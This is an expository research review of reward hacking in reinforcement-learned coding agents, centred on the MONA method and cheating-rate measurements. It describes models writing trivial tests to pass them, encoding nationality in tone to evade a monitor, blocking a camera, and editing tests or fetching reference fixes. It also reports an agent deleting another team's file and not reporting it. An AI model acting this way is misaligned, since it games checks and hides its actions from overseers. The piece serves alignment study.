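An agent rewarded on any proxy for maintainability may learn to score well on the proxy without writing maintainable code. There is good evidence of this when the proxy is a single automatic score. *Beyond Passing Tests* found reports in the literature of models making fixes that passed a code analyser but did not satisfy human reviewers, and of reinforcement learning producing trivial code. In the review's own experiments, repeatedly feeding an analyser's warnings back to a model reduced the warnings, but a language-model judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

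The gaming isn't inevitable. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) used an automatic quality score as part of the reward, and expert annotators agreed that the code had improved. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) bases its reward on both an analyser that looks for security flaws and tests of whether the program works. Without the tests, an empty program could score well because it has no security flaws.

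A quality reward can also penalise a sensible choice. For example, a reward for extensibility would push an agent towards a general interface even if the user will only ever search Python files. Gagar's criteria carry the opposite risk, because they treat unrelated refactoring and redundant helper functions as faults and put a patch in the bottom tier if it contains a confirmed rewrite that nobody asked for. But they also treat fixing the root cause and avoiding scattered special cases as strengths. A grader could reasonably praise `money.py` for removing a duplicated rule or mark it down for changing refunds when the user had reported only invoices.

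What happens to the code later determines whether the grader is right, and this is a reason to test agents on later tasks even if training on them is too expensive. *Beyond Passing Tests* recommends judging any technique by measures independent of its own signal. An obvious test for Gagar and for Mehta and colleagues' regression rule would be to give each trained agent's patches to the same second agent with a new request, and count how often the second agent succeeds.

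## How a longer horizon can teach multi-step reward hacking

Trajectory RL reinforces any early step that helps bring a later reward, and often that step is useful. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average number of files the agent examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9 over training. The share of attempts in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6 to 98.1 percent. Recovery improved much less. Among attempts with a failed command, the share that still solved the task rose from 63.9 to 66.8 percent. People hope a longer horizon will teach habits like examining files before editing, although the agent's attempts also became longer overall.

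The same process can reinforce steps that only make a flawed grader easier to satisfy. Suppose the billing agent must first write its own tests and is later rewarded for passing them. If it tests only invoices without discounts, every test is correct, but even the unrepaired program passes. Writing such tests earns no extra reward at the time, but makes the later reward almost certain.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch, because an early step can undermine the checks on later ones and because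 reinforcement learning can find strategies that no person understands. They therefore want to keep part of the training myopic.

### Replacing later rewards with approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After history $h$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(h,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

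MONA favours the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(h,a) + r^A(h,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or another language model. Training does not credit the action with any later reward.

Approval replaces the term that single-response training leaves out, much as far-sighted labels on single responses do. An agent trained this way can still learn to prepare for later turns if the overseer understands why the preparation is useful. An overseer who knows about the switch to yen could even approve of a shared rounding function because of it, although the switch falls outside the episode.

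Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy for the whole task if the approval $r^A$ equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy. If $r^A$ equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But both theorems measure success by the stated reward. If that reward has a flaw and the approval predicts the reward perfectly, the optimal policy includes the hack, and MONA will learn it. MONA's protection against reward hacking therefore depends on an overseer who approves of what the designers intended, even where the stated reward differs.

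The MONA paper also shows that an ordinary agent can gain from an action by influencing any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look promising to the overseer.

### Writing tests and then code

The main experiment resembles the billing example. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. Each episode has two steps:

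1. The model reads a problem and writes ten tests. A fixed language model scores them for validity and correctness but ignores how much of the problem they cover.
2. The model reads the problem and its own tests, then writes a program. The reward is the share of those tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length.

Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also trained the model's choice of tests.

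The test score has a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose, with invented pass rates, that the model's program passes 70 percent of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set. Ignoring discounting and the length penalty, the first step earns:

| Tests written | Test score after weighting | Program's score | Credit under ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
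| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary RL pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA removes that push, but nothing in this reward favours thorough tests either.

In ten training runs per method, models trained with ordinary RL wrote simple tests and programs that passed them but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA wrote programs that earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests. Models in both groups tried the hack during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain MONA's success.

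The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but in an artificial setting. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions so that training could improve its performance. Farquhar and colleagues believe this affected what the model explored. The model could also hack the second step alone by writing a program that handles only the test cases, and MONA does nothing to prevent that.

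### Hidden signals and a blocked camera

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

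The model trained with ordinary RL exceeded that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone when making its decision. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced its score. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

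The third setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward the training counted. A fully myopic agent trained with accurate approval did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found a horizon at which it did so without hacking.

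Heath (2026) studied the same grid again in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's published data from neural-network agents, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. The MONA agent with exact approval hacked the reward 0 percent of the time and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the exact approval with predictions from trained classifiers, which are a more realistic overseer. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

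That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can do very little is unlikely to be able to cheat. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath also attributes their low success rate to too little training.

### Approval that depends on results

Reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve approval in the loan application task by letting the overseer see how each step turned out. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone even though no one had trained it to.

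They therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much each depends on results. One of the safest is to have an overseer predict how useful a step will be without seeing what follows. The overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object. The method that depends most on results is to have the overseer watch the real attempt finish and pass the reward back, which is ordinary RL.

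MONA conflicts with methods that assign credit to each step by continuing the task from there to see how it ends, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did. Using these estimates as MONA's approval signal would make credit more accurate, but it would also bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

### The price of limited foresight

A MONA agent learns long-term strategies only if the overseer can recognise their value. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol baffled expert players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have discouraged it. In Go, the agent is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what the designers want, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. If the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that earns a high reward may be exploiting the flaw, and the overseer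 may be unable to tell.

Relying on approval could considerably limit what a model learns in repository work, because searches and ambitious redesigns are hard to rate in advance. In Shani and colleagues' simulated lessons, training on whole conversations beat training on far-sighted labels for single turns, which suggests that a model trained on approval would miss some of what it could learn from later rewards.

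Developers can compromise by counting real rewards for the next few steps and relying on approval for everything after that. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunities for multi-step hacks. Developers must also decide how large a step is, because an agent that can rewrite an entire repository in one step can do a great deal of reward hacking within that step.

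For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to first monitor agents more closely rather than use MONA, because people can still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. They see MONA as preparation for agents whose strategies people can't evaluate, and as an option where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable.

### The older debate about approval

Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014, and AI safety researchers have argued since then about whether approval is safer than an ordinary reward.

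Critics object that approval-based training discards useful information. When an agent sends an email, a trainer using ordinary RL can wait and reward the agent according to the reply, whereas an overseer giving approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Defenders answer that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because training can't wait years for feedback, and that they trust an overseer's prediction more than the agent's.

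They add that the overseer could watch a whole attempt and then rate each step separately. The critics answer that if the early steps misled the overseer about the final result, those steps would get high ratings too. The loan experiment supports the critics here, because approval based on results was enough to bring the hacking back.

Critics also point out that approval can be turned into a reward. Let $M(h,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$, and let training pay

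$$r'(h,a) = M(h,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(h',a')$$

where $h'$ is the next history. When an agent maximises the whole return from $r'$, the subtracted term cancels the value of the next step, so the value of each action is again $M(h,a)$. The far-sighted agent therefore makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximises approval directly. Defenders accept this but see no reason to do it, because the agent would have to work out by trial and error the credit that the overseer had already assigned.

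The disagreement that matters more in practice is about how much harm errors in feedback do. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. Defenders of rating each move say that a human rater would not have approved of the circling, so a modest mistake in the feedback would have done less damage. Critics reply that this works only where people already know what good play looks like. To rate an unfamiliar move, an overseer has to predict its results and judge how good they are, and mistakes in doing so can be as harmful as a flawed reward.

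Much therefore depends on whether the overseer stays more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. The two sides agree that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a myopic model. A model that can already plan may keep planning, and MONA only stops training from rewarding plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

### Cheating by current coding agents

Coding agents do exploit their graders. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues measured several ways in which rewards stopped reflecting real work:

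| Problem | Incidence before defences |
|---|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% |
| Grader itself applies the reference fix | 2.5% |

The last row is a fault in the tasks, not cheating by the agent. The first row may also include innocent cases, since programmers often read a project's history to understand its code.

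Editing a test takes one step. Looking up an answer takes two, because the agent earns nothing until it copies what it found. That meets Farquhar and colleagues' definition of multi-step reward hacking, but it requires very little planning, and anyone who sees the lookup can recognise it as cheating. Developers can also remove the opportunity, as Du and colleagues did by hiding the history, restricting network access and withholding the tests until grading. The Qwen team nearly eliminated illegitimate shortcuts, which is further evidence that developers can suppress cheating they know how to recognise.

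Cheating rates also differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a highly capable agent can evidently cheat very little, but it is 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

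Gray Swan's measure covers more than coding and combines several kinds of cheating, including tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This was a single shortcut that required no long plan. The overall rates don't show how much of the cheating was multi-step, or whether a longer training horizon caused any of it.

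A low rate of reward hacking can also have different causes. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model might leave the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch any tampering. It would behave like a model that is just trying to fix the bug until it encountered a grader it expected to fool.

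*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Variety in the training tasks could plausibly be one such pressure. Working out what the grader will check can help in every repository, while knowing how one company rounds its invoices helps in only one, so varied training might favour reward-seeking. This pressure wouldn't depend on the length of the tasks, and a reward-seeking model may need only single-step shortcuts. If its training also covered long trajectories, though, it could learn to prepare shortcuts many turns in advance.

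Evidence that current training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2026 that later versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run were more inclined to do what they predicted their grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The Olmo result comes from a course project on a different model with different training, so it limits how far the o3 finding generalises but does not refute it.
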